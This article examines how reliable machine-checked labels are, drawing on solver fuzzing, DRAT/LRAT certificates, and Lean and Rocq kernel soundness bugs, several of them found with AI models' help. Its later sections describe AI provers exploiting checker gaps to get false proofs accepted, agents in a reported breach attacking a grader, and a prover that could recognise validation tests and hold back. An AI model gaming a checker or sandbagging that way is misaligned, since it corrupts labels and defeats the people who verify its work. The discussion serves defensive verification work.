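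Carneiro argues that writing a second checker from scratch should work better than testing alone. Soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur in cases the developer never considered, so the developer's own tests miss them. Someone writing a new checker may handle those cases correctly. He also warns against relying on the kernel's simplicity. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel, but some appeared in Lean 4 after developers extended the kernel, partly to make it faster.

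The argument depends on the checkers being independent, and a shared specification limits that. In the discussion of the Arena, Breitner wrote that people writing new checkers have little guidance beyond the behaviour of the official kernel. For example, an early version of nanoda accepted declarations that were labelled as theorems but were not statements. Breitner said that nobody could use this to prove a contradiction, but Bailey changed nanoda to match the official kernel anyway. Matching the official kernel could also mean copying a real mistake. Having several checkers also doesn't help if Lean's logic itself is inconsistent, since they would all correctly apply the same bad rules.

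### SAT results inside Lean

Lean can also use SAT solvers. The tactic `bv_decide` proves statements about fixed-length strings of bits, such as the 32-bit integers in a computer program. It translates the negation of the statement into a formula, and an external solver tries to show that the formula is unsatisfiable. If the solver succeeds, it returns an LRAT proof, which a checker written in Lean verifies.

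Lean's library contains a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable whenever this checker returns "true", and another that links the formula to the original statement. A wrong translation therefore can't produce a false theorem. The ordinary SAT chain lacks this safeguard.

Running the LRAT checker inside the kernel would be too slow for long proofs, so Lean compiles it and adds the result as an axiom. In Breitner's thread, Kim Morrison suggested telling users that they need not trust the solver but must trust the tactic's checking code. They must also trust Lean's compiler, which nobody has verified as CakeML's has been. The Lean Language Reference describes `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy, because the extra code is fixed and people have vetted it. A judge that permits only the three standard axioms would still reject its proofs.

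For a question that is already a formula, cake_lpr is the better choice because its correctness proof extends to the machine code. Lean is more useful when translating the question into a formula is itself a likely source of error, or when the SAT result is one step in a larger theorem.

### Richer statements, a larger checker

Lean theorems can also be about objects such as curves and infinite sets, so certified labels can cover far more of mathematics with Lean than with SAT formulas. But Lean needs a much more complicated checker than LRAT does, because Lean's kernel has to substitute terms into one another, unfold definitions, compare the results and derive an induction rule for each new type. The official kernel also has no proof of correctness comparable to cake_lpr's.

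Checking time is also harder to predict, because a short Lean proof can require a long computation. One of the Arena's tests is a valid proof of only 111 kilobytes. The official kernel takes 14 seconds to accept it, nano-lean takes about a millisecond, and lean4lean wrongly rejects it.

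## Wrong answers found in solvers and their proof tools

Certificates take extra computing time and leave some test items without labels, so they are worth having only if solvers sometimes give wrong answers and checkers catch them. Most of the evidence comes from fuzzers, which are programs that generate huge numbers of test inputs, run the software on each and record any failures.

### Wrong answers and crashes

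In *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers* (2010), Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere fuzzed SAT solvers and solvers for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), which can also require something to hold for every value of a variable. They found crashes, "satisfying" assignments that did not satisfy the formula, and wrong answers about whether a solution existed. They also shrank the failing inputs with a delta debugger, a program that removes part of the formula, reruns the solver and keeps the change if the failure persists. This leaves the developer with a few clauses to study instead of hundreds.

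SMT solvers extend SAT solving to formulas about things like numbers, arrays and text. Mansur, Christakis and colleagues (2020), who built the fuzzer STORM, separate bugs that crash an SMT solver from bugs that make it return a wrong answer. A researcher who uses the solver to label problems gets no label from a crash but a wrong label from a wrong answer.

| Correct answer | Solver answers "yes" | Solver answers "no" | Solver answers "unknown" | Solver crashes |
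|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | no bug | class A | class C | class D |
| No | class B | no bug | class C | class D |

Mansur and colleagues call class A bugs critical. A wrong "yes" is easier to catch, because anyone can check the assignment.

When a fuzzer writes an SMT formula from scratch, nobody knows the right answer. Mansur and colleagues explain that an early fuzzer of this kind therefore looked mainly for crashes. It could expose a wrong "no" only when two solvers disagreed. A fuzzer can instead build the formula so that a chosen assignment satisfies it. The right answer is then "yes", and any solver that answers "no" is wrong.

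Comparing solvers is still a common way to find wrong answers. *Once4All* (2025), which uses GPT-4 to write the programs that generate test formulas, defines a soundness bug as two solvers giving opposite answers to the same formula. One of them must be wrong, but this definition misses any mistake that both solvers make. The *Once4All* fuzzer can start from existing formulas, and earlier researchers had collected about 3,700 that triggered bugs in major solvers such as Z3 and cvc5. Those bugs can include crashes as well as wrong answers.

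### Five solvers with the same wrong answer

Solvers do share mistakes. Paxian and Biere (2026), in *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, tested solvers for maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT. A MaxSAT problem has hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and soft clauses, each with a penalty for violating it. The solver has to find the solution with the lowest total penalty. One of their examples, after shrinking, has the hard clauses (a or f), (c or e) and (d), and these soft clauses:

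| Soft clause | Penalty |
|---|---|
| (not a) | 2 |
| (not b or not c) | 2 |
| (a or d) | 1 |
| (not c or b) | 3 |
| (not e or c or not f) | 1 |
| (not f or c or not b) | 1 |

Microsoft's Z3 and the top four solvers from the exact track of the 2022 MaxSAT Evaluation, an annual competition, all reported that the lowest possible penalty was 2. A sixth solver, EvalMaxSAT, found a solution with a penalty of 1. This solution makes d, e and f true and the other variables false, which violates only (not e or c or not f).

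No solution does better, because a penalty of 0 would require every clause to hold, which is impossible. The clause (not a) makes a false, so (a or f) makes f true. If c were false, e would have to be true, and (not e or c or not f) would fail. So c is true, and (not c or b) makes b true. But then (not b or not c) fails.

Five of the six solvers were wrong, so a majority vote would have produced the wrong label. Three of the five use the same program, SCIP, to simplify the formula first, and they gave correct results when Paxian and Biere switched SCIP off. EvalMaxSAT's solution shows that the other five were wrong, and anyone can check it. If all six solvers had reported 2, the comparison would not have revealed an error.

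### Why the counts are not error rates

Paxian and Biere tested 43 competition solvers in four groups. For each group they ran seven formula generators for 100 hours each, and spent roughly another 100 hours shrinking the inputs that caused failures. Exact solvers must find the lowest penalty, while anytime solvers return the best solution they have when time runs out.

| Group | Solvers | Distinct failures |
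|---|---|---|
| 2022, exact | 10 | 61 |
| 2023, exact | 11 | 72 |
| 2023, anytime | 7 | 41 |
| 2024, exact | 15 | 45 |

The total of 219 failures counts each kind of misbehavior once per solver, however often it occurs. It includes crashes and suspicious slowness as well as wrong minimums. But nearly all the exact solvers from 2022 and 2023 had the failure that Paxian and Biere consider most serious, which is reporting a minimum and a matching solution when a better solution exists.

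In 2024 the competition's organisers, who included Paxian, required every solver to pass a set of the shrunken formulas. Failures in exact solvers fell from more than six per solver in 2023 to three. At least two teams also ran the fuzzer while developing their solvers. The comparison is rough because the solvers in a group shared the same testing time, but each 2024 solver processed more formulas than each 2023 one, so the improvement is probably real.

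A good result for one version of a solver may not hold for the next. EvalMaxSAT was the only exact solver from 2022 with no failures, but its 2023 version had five.

These figures don't measure how likely a solver is to give a wrong answer in ordinary use. Paxian and Biere use them to measure how powerful their fuzzers are, and they designed the generators to reach unusual parts of the solvers' code. Of the 45 failures in the 2024 solvers, 18 occurred only with penalties above 2⁶² (about 4.6 × 10¹⁸), whereas real competition problems often have small or equal penalties. Estimating the error rate in ordinary use would require checking answers to a random sample of ordinary problems.

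A researcher building a test for an AI model may not be using ordinary problems, though. A test made of small random or deliberately strange formulas resembles a fuzzer's output more than the industrial problems on which solvers' reputation is based, so the researcher has more reason to ask for certificates.

### Checking each step while the solver runs

Certificates can also expose mistakes that don't affect the final answer. When Pollitt and colleagues extended the solver CaDiCaL to write LRAT proofs, they first built in an LRAT checker that tested each proof step as the solver produced it. They then fuzzed the solver and checker together with Mobical, a testing tool that comes with CaDiCaL.

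A tester who sees only the final answer can't detect a faulty deduction if the formula is unsatisfiable anyway. With the internal checker, the faulty step triggers an error close to the code that caused it. Pollitt and colleagues report that this helped them find and fix bugs much more efficiently, though they don't give the number of bugs. The whole extension took about two months, of which only two weeks went to producing proofs for the main search and all of CaDiCaL's simplification methods.

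They also fuzzed an earlier CaDiCaL extension by other researchers that wrote proofs in the FRAT format. The extension immediately produced failing proofs, particularly for formulas with single-literal clauses. Failing proofs reduce coverage but don't make any label wrong.

Pollitt and colleagues fuzzed their own version, then ran it on the 2022 competition problems. The only faulty proofs were files that one of their machines had corrupted. This is better evidence about ordinary use than the fuzzing results are, although it covers only one solver and one year's problems.

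### Competition answers whose proofs failed

In *Two Flavors of DRAT*, Rebola-Pardo and Biere (2019) reran the solvers from the 2017 SAT Competition on its unsatisfiable problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each for the solver and the checker DRAT-trim. The solvers returned "unsatisfiable" 2,085 times. DRAT-trim accepted 1,857 of the proofs, ran out of time on 220 and rejected eight.

Every formula in the experiment was unsatisfiable, so the rejected proofs don't show that a solver gave a wrong answer, and the experiment couldn't have caught a solver that wrongly answers "no" to a satisfiable formula. The experiment measured coverage, the share of correct answers that could be certified. A researcher who accepted only certified answers would have lost 11% of the correct ones, nearly all because checking took too long.

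Rebola-Pardo and Biere don't give a cause for the eight rejections. They point out that a developer with a rejected proof has trouble telling whether the solver or the checker is wrong. The cause may also be that the two programs follow different versions of the DRAT rules.

### When the checker ignores a deletion

DRAT proofs include instructions to delete clauses, but DRAT-trim and other fast checkers ignore these instructions for clauses with one true literal and all others false. Such a clause may be the checker's only reason for treating that literal as true. Under the definition of DRAT, deleting the clause also removes whatever followed from it alone. Fast checkers keep the clause because undoing its consequences would disrupt the index that makes them fast.

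A checker would be unsound if it deleted a unit clause but kept the value that clause had forced. For example, the formula whose only clause is (x) is satisfiable. Suppose a proof deletes (x) and then adds (not x), while the checker still treats x as true. The addition passes the RAT test because no remaining clause contains x. But (not x) contradicts the stored value of x, so the checker would declare the formula unsatisfiable.

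A checker can handle this safely in two ways. If it deletes (x) and also undoes the assignment that makes x true, it accepts (not x) but finds no contradiction. If it ignores the deletion, as DRAT-trim does, (x) is still present when it reaches the step that adds (not x), and the RAT test fails.

Rebola-Pardo and Biere give a general argument that ignoring deletions is sound. A checker that skips some instructions is in effect checking an edited proof without those lines. If the edited proof is valid, the formula is unsatisfiable, even if the original proof is not valid. They give short examples of a valid proof that DRAT-trim rejects and an invalid one that it accepts, and the formula is unsatisfiable in both cases. Their argument assumes that the checker has no programming errors, but running a verified LRAT checker afterwards removes the need for that assumption.

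The mismatch was very common. In the 2017 rerun, DRAT-trim ignored at least one deletion in 95% of the proofs it accepted, and more than a thousand in 44% of them. Rebola-Pardo and Cruz-Filipe, in *Complete and Efficient DRAT Proof Checking*, then built the first checker that follows the definition. It rejected more than half of a sample of 44 proofs that DRAT-trim accepted, but agreed with DRAT-trim on all 11 CaDiCaL proofs in the sample.

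Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo (2020), in *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken*, repeated the test on a larger scale with a faster checker. It rejected 2,762 (77%) of 3,605 proofs from solvers in the 2018 competition. A rate that high could easily have meant that the checker was faulty, so they had it write a small certificate for each rejection, showing which step failed and why. A simpler program confirmed all 2,762 rejections.

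They traced the problem to MiniSat, an older solver that 30 of the 36 solvers in the 2018 competition built on. Once MiniSat has established that x is true, it saves memory by discarding clauses that x satisfies, which can include (x) itself. An early patch that made MiniSat write proofs recorded this as a deletion, although the solver continued to treat x as true. A checker that carries out the deletion may then fail to confirm later steps. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo published small patches that prevent this. They don't know whether solvers started writing the unnecessary deletions before checkers started ignoring them.

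The mismatch is not known to have produced a wrong label. But a new checker written from the published definition would have rejected most of the proofs, which makes it harder to confirm a result with an independent checker.

Ignoring these deletions can also make a checker reject a proof that is valid by the definition. Some solvers simplify a formula by adding temporary clauses and deleting them afterwards. If the checker keeps one of these clauses, a later RAT step that depends on its absence may fail. Solver developers can work around this, but doing so takes extra bookkeeping and computing time. Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo's checker follows the definition and was slightly faster than DRAT-trim on the proofs it accepted, so speed no longer seems a strong reason to ignore the deletions.

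### Proofs for optimisation problems

Certificates also exist for problems whose answer is a number. To certify that 1 is the lowest penalty in the earlier example, a solver must provide a solution with a penalty of 1 and a proof that no solution has a lower one. VeriPB checks such proofs for problems with pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities such as 2a + 3b + c ≥ 3 over variables that are 0 or 1. VIPR is a certificate format with a similar purpose for integer programming, where variables can take other whole-number values. CakeML has verified checkers for both, and the SAT competitions use the pseudo-Boolean one, cake_pb.

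Paxian and Biere fuzzed three MaxSAT solvers that write VeriPB proofs and found a case in which VeriPB confirmed a wrong answer. In the shrunken test formula, the penalty for making a variable x true is 10,423,761,748,800,001 and the penalty for making it false is 10,423,761,748,799,999, so false is better by 2. The solver CGSS read these penalties as floating-point numbers, a format that can't represent odd numbers of this size, and rounded both to 10,423,761,748,800,000. It returned a solution with x true, and VeriPB reported that verification had succeeded. Another solver, Pacose, returned the solution with the lower penalty, and VeriPB accepted that too.

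VeriPB could accept both because it didn't compare the proof with the solver's printed answer. CGSS's proof contained a correct best solution, but CGSS printed a different one. Version 2 of VeriPB requires the solver to restate its result at the end of the proof and checks that statement, but a separate program still has to compare it with the printed result.

With the newer versions of CGSS and VeriPB, the fuzzer found no more accepted proofs with wrong minimums, but both programs still crashed on some inputs and some proofs failed to verify. The third solver, QMaxSATpb, often crashed, but the fuzzer found no accepted proof with a wrong minimum for it. Pacose, whose developers had used the fuzzer throughout, passed every test whose penalties were within its supported range.

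This kind of error can't arise in the same way when a SAT solver answers "no", because an accepted proof of unsatisfiability covers the whole answer. When the answer is a number or a particular solution, a researcher should take the label from the statement that the checker confirmed, not from what the solver printed.

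## False theorems accepted by proof checkers

A proof assistant's kernel is software, and several kernels have accepted proofs of false statements. Developers call a flaw that allows this a soundness bug, and they usually demonstrate it by getting the kernel to accept a proof of False, which is a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone with such a proof can get the checker to certify any label, right or wrong.

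### The record before 2026

Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq, comes with a file, *critical-bugs.md*, that lists the critical bugs found since version 8.0. The edition for version 8.20 lists 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones, and one fixed bug that probably nobody could have exploited. Some of these bugs don't directly give a proof of False but are faults such as buffer overflows, which an attacker might be able to use to construct one. In one case, Rocq could give two things the same name when translating names into the programming language OCaml, and it ended up treating True and False as identical.

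Many entries include an estimate of how likely the bug was to cause trouble. An error in the code that checks recursive definitions probably affected every release from version 5 to 8.1, but the entry describes an accidental exploit as improbable. Several other bugs can be exploited only with a plugin or a file built for the purpose. A bug that "could be exploited by mistake" was discovered when the developer Enrico Tassi ran coqchk, Rocq's separate checker, on a large mathematical library.

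Two of the unfixed bugs can hide an unsafe setting from Rocq's list of a proof's assumptions. The developers rate the risk as moderate for people who don't run coqchk and zero for those who do, because coqchk rejects the resulting files. But from version 8.11 to 8.18, coqchk shared a bug with Rocq that could make both programs treat built-in types as interchangeable with anything else when comparing modules.

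According to Carneiro, news of such bugs in Coq was one reason Lean's developers wanted a simpler kernel. He lists three features they nevertheless added to Lean 4's kernel: fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types, and primitive projections (a built-in way to extract one component of a structure). All three have since played a part in soundness problems.

As early as 2022, a bug in the arithmetic let the official kernel accept a false proof. Nanoda, a second checker, rejected it. Carneiro also found a bug while trying to prove lean4lean correct. He reports that most of the bugs and oddities he found in that work also exist in the official kernel, because lean4lean follows the kernel's code so closely.

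Bugs can also crash a kernel. *Test "constlevels"*, from the Lean Kernel Arena, contains a malformed proof that corrupted the official Lean kernel's memory. Version 4.28 crashed on it, but the nanoda checker did not. A crash leaves the researcher without a label but doesn't produce a wrong one.

### Searching for bugs with AI models

In December 2025, Rute warned on the Lean forum that an AI system might exploit quirks of Lean, possibly even a true soundness bug, to make a bad proof look good. He added that this had been rare so far.

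Automated provers had already exploited gaps in the software around the kernel. *LeanTree* (2025) describes a prover that sent its steps to the Lean REPL, a tool that lets other software run tactics one at a time. The REPL did not have the kernel check everything the tactics produced. It accepted 12 incorrect proofs that the prover found for problems from the MiniF2F benchmark, including one that Lean itself rejects. A prover can find such gaps through ordinary search, because it tries many steps and keeps whatever the checker accepts.

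The REPL's developers responded by having the kernel check the whole proof after each tactic. This stopped the false proofs, but for a time the REPL also rejected valid proofs that split into cases.

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 search several proof checkers for proofs of False, with hints from experts. The model found seven for Rocq, two for nanoda, one for lean4lean and none for the official Lean kernel. Stérin cautioned that the hints were unequal across the systems, so the counts do not show which checker is most reliable.

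One of the Rocq bugs credited to Stérin is in the guard checker, which must ensure that every recursive definition eventually stops. Without this check, a "proof" of any statement could call itself forever. *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, a VulnCheck security advisory that credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard, explains that when a group of functions called one another, the guard checker checked only each function's calls to itself. If there were none, it treated the functions' parameters as unchanging, and so failed to detect a parameter that grew with every call from one function to another.

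Lean's kernel derives an induction rule for each type and builds recursion from those rules, so it has no guard checker. That may have helped Lean in Stérin's search, although Carneiro thinks it is too early to say which design is simpler overall.

The official Lean kernel had a soundness bug, despite the zero in Stérin's search. Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 on 22 July 2026 to fix it, according to Lean's release notes (2026). VulnCheck's *Lean 4 before 4.32.2 Kernel Accepts Opaque Declaration* lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected, so the bug was already there when Stérin ran his search.

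The kernel normally checks that a definition contains no undefined variables, but it skipped this check for opaque definitions, whose contents later proofs cannot unfold. A program running alongside the kernel could make it store a temporary variable as a proof of False, remove the variable, and then submit an opaque definition that used it. The list of axioms for the resulting theorem would have shown a user nothing suspicious.

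Comparator was not affected. It checks an exported copy of the proof, so the attacker's program never runs alongside the kernel that gives the verdict.

### The Collatz case

The bug that came to light a few days later did affect Comparator. It first appeared in a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

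On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, one of the creators of CakeML, published a disproof he produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. The official Lean kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug.

Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. Leonardo de Moura, who launched Lean, then wrote an account of what went wrong, which skybrian excerpted on the forum Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

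The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a tree could be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This type is nested because trees occur inside another type, the list. To check such a definition, the kernel generates a special version of the list type for trees. If the outer type has a parameter that its contents never mention, the parameter drops out of the special version, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A badly formed expression there could lead the kernel to accept a proof of False.

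Ordinary Lean code would not trigger this, because the elaborator checks the same position and reports the error. To trigger it, the author of the proof has to write a program that sends the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the position that the official kernel skipped, but the older version had an unrelated bug in its handling of projections. A projection takes one component out of a structure, such as the horizontal coordinate of a point, and names the structure's type. Nanoda did not check that the named type was correct, so it accepted the badly formed expression in Kumar's proof.

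Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Chris Bailey's checker already had the fix a week before Gopinathan's report. The AI model might therefore have read about one of the two bugs instead of discovering it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that several people found bugs in the same weeks because models strong enough to find them had just become available. Nobody has settled which explanation is right. The answer matters for judging what the model can do, since combining a published bug with a new one is easier than finding both.

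### Later fixes

The developers then looked for related problems. Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.33.0 list a dozen kernel changes and state whether each soundness bug among them affected Comparator users. The table also includes the three soundness bugs in Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.34.0.

| Version | What was wrong | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | The kernel accepted undefined variables in opaque definitions | Not Comparator users |
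| 4.32.2, 28 July | The kernel did not check some parameters in nested types | Comparator users, including some who also ran an outdated nanoda |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | The kernel failed to recognise some types that might be propositions | Comparator users who did not also run a checker such as nanoda |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | A user's names could clash with the kernel's internal names for nested types | Not Comparator users |
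| 4.33.0, 10 August | Fault in the module system | Not Comparator users |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Answers about whether two expressions are equal depended on earlier questions | Nanoda catches the known exploits |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | The kernel treated some types of unknown status as data | Nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | Checkers that do not use this runtime were safe |

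Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had years earlier written a checker for Lean 3, reported all three September bugs after a search with OpenAI's internal models. Each bug requires a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources.

The equality bug is surprising because every answer the kernel stored was correct. The kernel's equality test never accepts different expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and treated everything in a group as equal. Its answer about A and C therefore depended on whether it had already compared each of them with B. A crafted input exploited this to create a self-contradictory induction rule. One of OpenAI's agents then built two exploits from the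 bug.

The bug that nanoda shared concerns the difference between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Suppose one proof that there is a number below 10 uses 3 and another uses 7. If Lean let people extract the number from a proof, the equality of the proofs would imply that 3 equals 7, so the kernel forbids this. But when the kernel couldn't determine whether a type was a proposition, it treated it as a non-proposition instead of rejecting the input, and the rule did not apply. Lean4lean, the checker that follows the official kernel most closely, is believed not to have the bug, so it may have been right where the more independent nanoda was wrong.

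The runtime is the supporting software that manages memory while a Lean program runs. It counts the references to each object so it can free the memory when none remain. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the counter overflow. The runtime would then free an object still in use, and the attacker could use the damage to produce a proof of False. Lean4lean depends on this runtime because it is itself a Lean program, but Nanoda is written in Rust and doesn't.

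Version 4.34.0 also requires a newer release of GMP, the library that does the kernel's arithmetic on large numbers, because older releases have bugs that can make Lean unsound in rare cases. According to The Lean Language Reference, Lean's portable Linux builds had used one of those older releases. The kernel now rejects numbers larger than 128 megabytes unless the user raises the limit.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that is short enough to fit in a screenshot. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that it exploits a Lean function for extracting part of a string. Given a request for one byte at an enormously high position, the function's definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the result was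 empty and by compiled evaluation that it wasn't.

Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find the mismatch while trying out a new method of code review. The mismatch affected all stable Lean versions up to 4.33.1. The Lean team fixed the memory problem about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch five days later. The bug was outside the kernel. The proof depends on the extra axiom that compiled evaluation adds, so a judge that allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected it even before the fixes.

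Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) tracks another flaw in Rocq, in the part that prevents types from containing themselves in paradoxical ways. The entry dates from August, and the Linux distribution Fedora closed it in October by updating Rocq. Such bugs are now listed in the same public catalogue as flaws in browsers and operating systems.

### Accidents and searches

Using two checkers protects much better against accidental errors than against a search for errors. Suppose each checker accepts one in 10,000 accidentally faulty proofs, and the two fail independently. Then only one in 100 million such proofs gets past both. If honest mistakes produce 10,000 faulty proofs, the chance that any gets past both is about 0.01%.

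A search can go on until it succeeds. After 100 million random attempts at the same rates, the chance of having found a faulty proof that both checkers accept is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^(10⁸) ≈ 63%

Faulty proofs that pass both checkers are rare, so a model is unlikely to find one by accident. A model that can read the checkers' source code does not have to guess at random, so it may need far fewer attempts. A capable enough search will fail only if no such proof exists.

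That is still possible when each checker has a bug, because two bugs don't automatically combine. Every step of the proof has to get past both programs, and nanoda will usually reject a step that exploits a bug found only in the official kernel. The Collatz bug was unusually easy to combine with others. The official kernel ignored the unchecked parameter, so an attacker could put any faulty expression there, including whatever kind the other checker missed. Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 warn of this and advise people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda along with Lean.

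The risk of false labels depends a lot on who or what writes the proofs. Nobody trains an ordinary SAT solver to get bad proofs past its checker, so the main concern there is accidental failure. When developers train or select an AI prover for accepted proofs, they are searching for anything the checker accepts, which can include bad proofs even if nobody wants the prover to cheat. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) compares a proof checker to the grader in an evaluation, and notes that in July the AI agents behind the Hugging Face breach attacked the grader before anything else.

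Wrong labels from a search would also be concentrated on the hardest statements. Suppose a prover works on 1,000 statements and their negations, and settles 700 of the statements with valid proofs. It keeps searching on the other 300 and finds an exploit that gets either answer accepted. If it picks the wrong answer half the time, 150 labels are wrong, all on statements that were too hard for it to settle with a valid proof. Coverage would appear to have risen from 70% to 100%.

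A researcher can test for accepted false theorems by including some statements already known to be false, which the prover can only get accepted by cheating or through a faulty checker. The researcher can also ask for a proof of the opposite answer after the prover has succeeded. If the checker accepts both proofs, something is wrong with it. Neither test works reliably if the prover can recognise it and hold back.

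### Are two checkers enough?

In his account of the Collatz case, de Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. He adds that users need up-to-date versions of both. Later cases partly support his conclusion. Nanoda rejects the two exploits that OpenAI's agent built, and running it protected Comparator users from one of the bugs fixed in version 4.33.0. Once a bug is fixed, researchers can also recheck their saved proofs and withdraw any bad labels.

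But the bug concerning proofs and data weakens De Moura's argument. A single false proof passed both nanoda and the official kernel, this time apparently because they made the same mistake rather than because each had an unrelated bug. His point about updates is also incomplete, because updating protects against published bugs, and a search may find an unpublished one. The current versions reject the Collatz "disproof", but that doesn't rule out undiscovered bugs, since the July versions of both checkers would likewise have rejected every false proof known in June.

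Lean4lean did not catch the Collatz bug, because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel. In its notes on the fix, the Lean team promises to invest in more independent checkers and more testing.

Lawrence Paulson, who helped to create the proof assistant Isabelle, criticises how much code people have to trust in systems like Lean in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that somebody may find a terrible one tomorrow.

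Isabelle and related systems such as HOL Light have kernels with only a few basic rules. HOL Light's is about 500 lines long. Code outside the kernel uses those rules to construct recursive functions and inductive types, and it must prove each step. A bug in that code makes the proof fail rather than letting the kernel accept a false theorem.

Carneiro's history of Lean gives Paulson's objection some support. Lean 3 translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel. This was slow and couldn't handle every definition, so the developers moved the work into the kernel for Lean 4. The Collatz bug was in that kernel code. In Lean 3, a mistake in the translation would probably have led the kernel to reject the definition rather than accept a false theorem.

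A smaller kernel has drawbacks too. Lean's kernel can do long computations quickly partly because it has special code for them. Lean also keeps a complete proof that others can re-check, which a researcher who wants certificates for labels needs. HOL Light is designed mainly to produce theorems, and users who want a stored proof have to arrange for one. A small kernel also would not have prevented the September problems with Lean's runtime and the GMP library, which lie outside the kernel's logic.

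Besides independent checkers and small kernels, *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* mentions proving the kernel correct, which is also easier when the kernel is small. Kumar and others have done this for HOL Light with Candle, a program they built with CakeML. For Lean, the work on lean4lean is unfinished. Carneiro points out that, by Gödel's theorem, Lean cannot prove its own soundness outright, so the proof must assume something stronger than Lean's logic.

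Verifying a kernel shows that the program follows the rules, but a theorem is only as reliable as the rules. De Moura describes the Collatz bug as an error in the program, not a hole in Lean's theory, and the later fixes also concern the software. For some theorems, it's enough that the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. One example is a theorem that no whole number has a certain property, where a program can test each number. If the theorem were false, some number would have the property, and Lean could prove that by running the test, which would contradict the theorem. The Collatz conjecture doesn't have this form, because no fixed amount of computation shows that a starting number never reaches 1. For such statements, consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a proved theorem is true.

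## Whether the checked statement was the intended one

Even a bug-free checker certifies only the formal statement it is given, and a statement that doesn't match the researcher's question can be much easier to prove.

A problem from one of OpenAI's early experiments with Lean shows how small the difference between the checked statement and the intended one can be. In the problem, f(x) = ax + b and g(x) = bx + a, where a and b are different numbers, and f(g(x)) − g(f(x)) = b − a for every x. The task is to find a + b. The left side equals a² − b² + b − a, so a² = b². Since a and b differ, a + b must be 0.

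Bolton Bailey noticed on the Lean forum that, in the formal version, the line that should have defined g defined f a second time. The statement thus assumed both f(x) = ax + b and f(x) = bx + a. Setting x = 0 gives a = b, which contradicts the assumption that a and b differ, so Lean would accept a proof that a + b = 0 or that a + b = 5. Someone from OpenAI replied that the typo had made the problem much easier, that student contractors had written the statements, and that the proof was still valid for the statement as shown.

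A tester can catch this kind of mistake by asking for a proof of the opposite conclusion from the same assumptions. Asking for a proof that the whole statement is false won't catch it, because the flawed statement is true and its negation has no proof.

Default values cause a different kind of mismatch. A function in Lean must return something for every input, so library authors pick a value for cases that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example with the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. Let N be the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so in Lean N is 0. A researcher who asked whether N is even could get a certified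 "yes" even though N does not exist.

### How often formal statements miss the question

The best count of mismatches between formal and ordinary wording comes from MiniF2F, a widely used benchmark of 488 school and olympiad problems with formal statements. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found mismatches in more than half of the problems and published a corrected version of the benchmark in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*. Their count includes simplifications that leave the answer unchanged, so it is not a label error rate.

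Translations by AI systems can be worse. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book, of which the system had proved about 60%, and found that this was exactly the material already in Lean's library Mathlib. These are individual readers' comments and not based on a random sample. Still, all 45,000 declarations had passed Lean's check. Meta had also tested whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI models, which may misread a passage in the same way as the translator.

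Formal statements of famous open problems have had similar faults. In March 2025 Kim Morrison pointed out one in a Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. The statement took the initial conditions as given and then read "a smooth solution exists or it breaks down". The real question is whether all starting flows stay smooth or some don't. For a single starting flow, if breaking down just means having no smooth solution, the statement has the form "A or not A", which can be proved without knowing anything about fluids.

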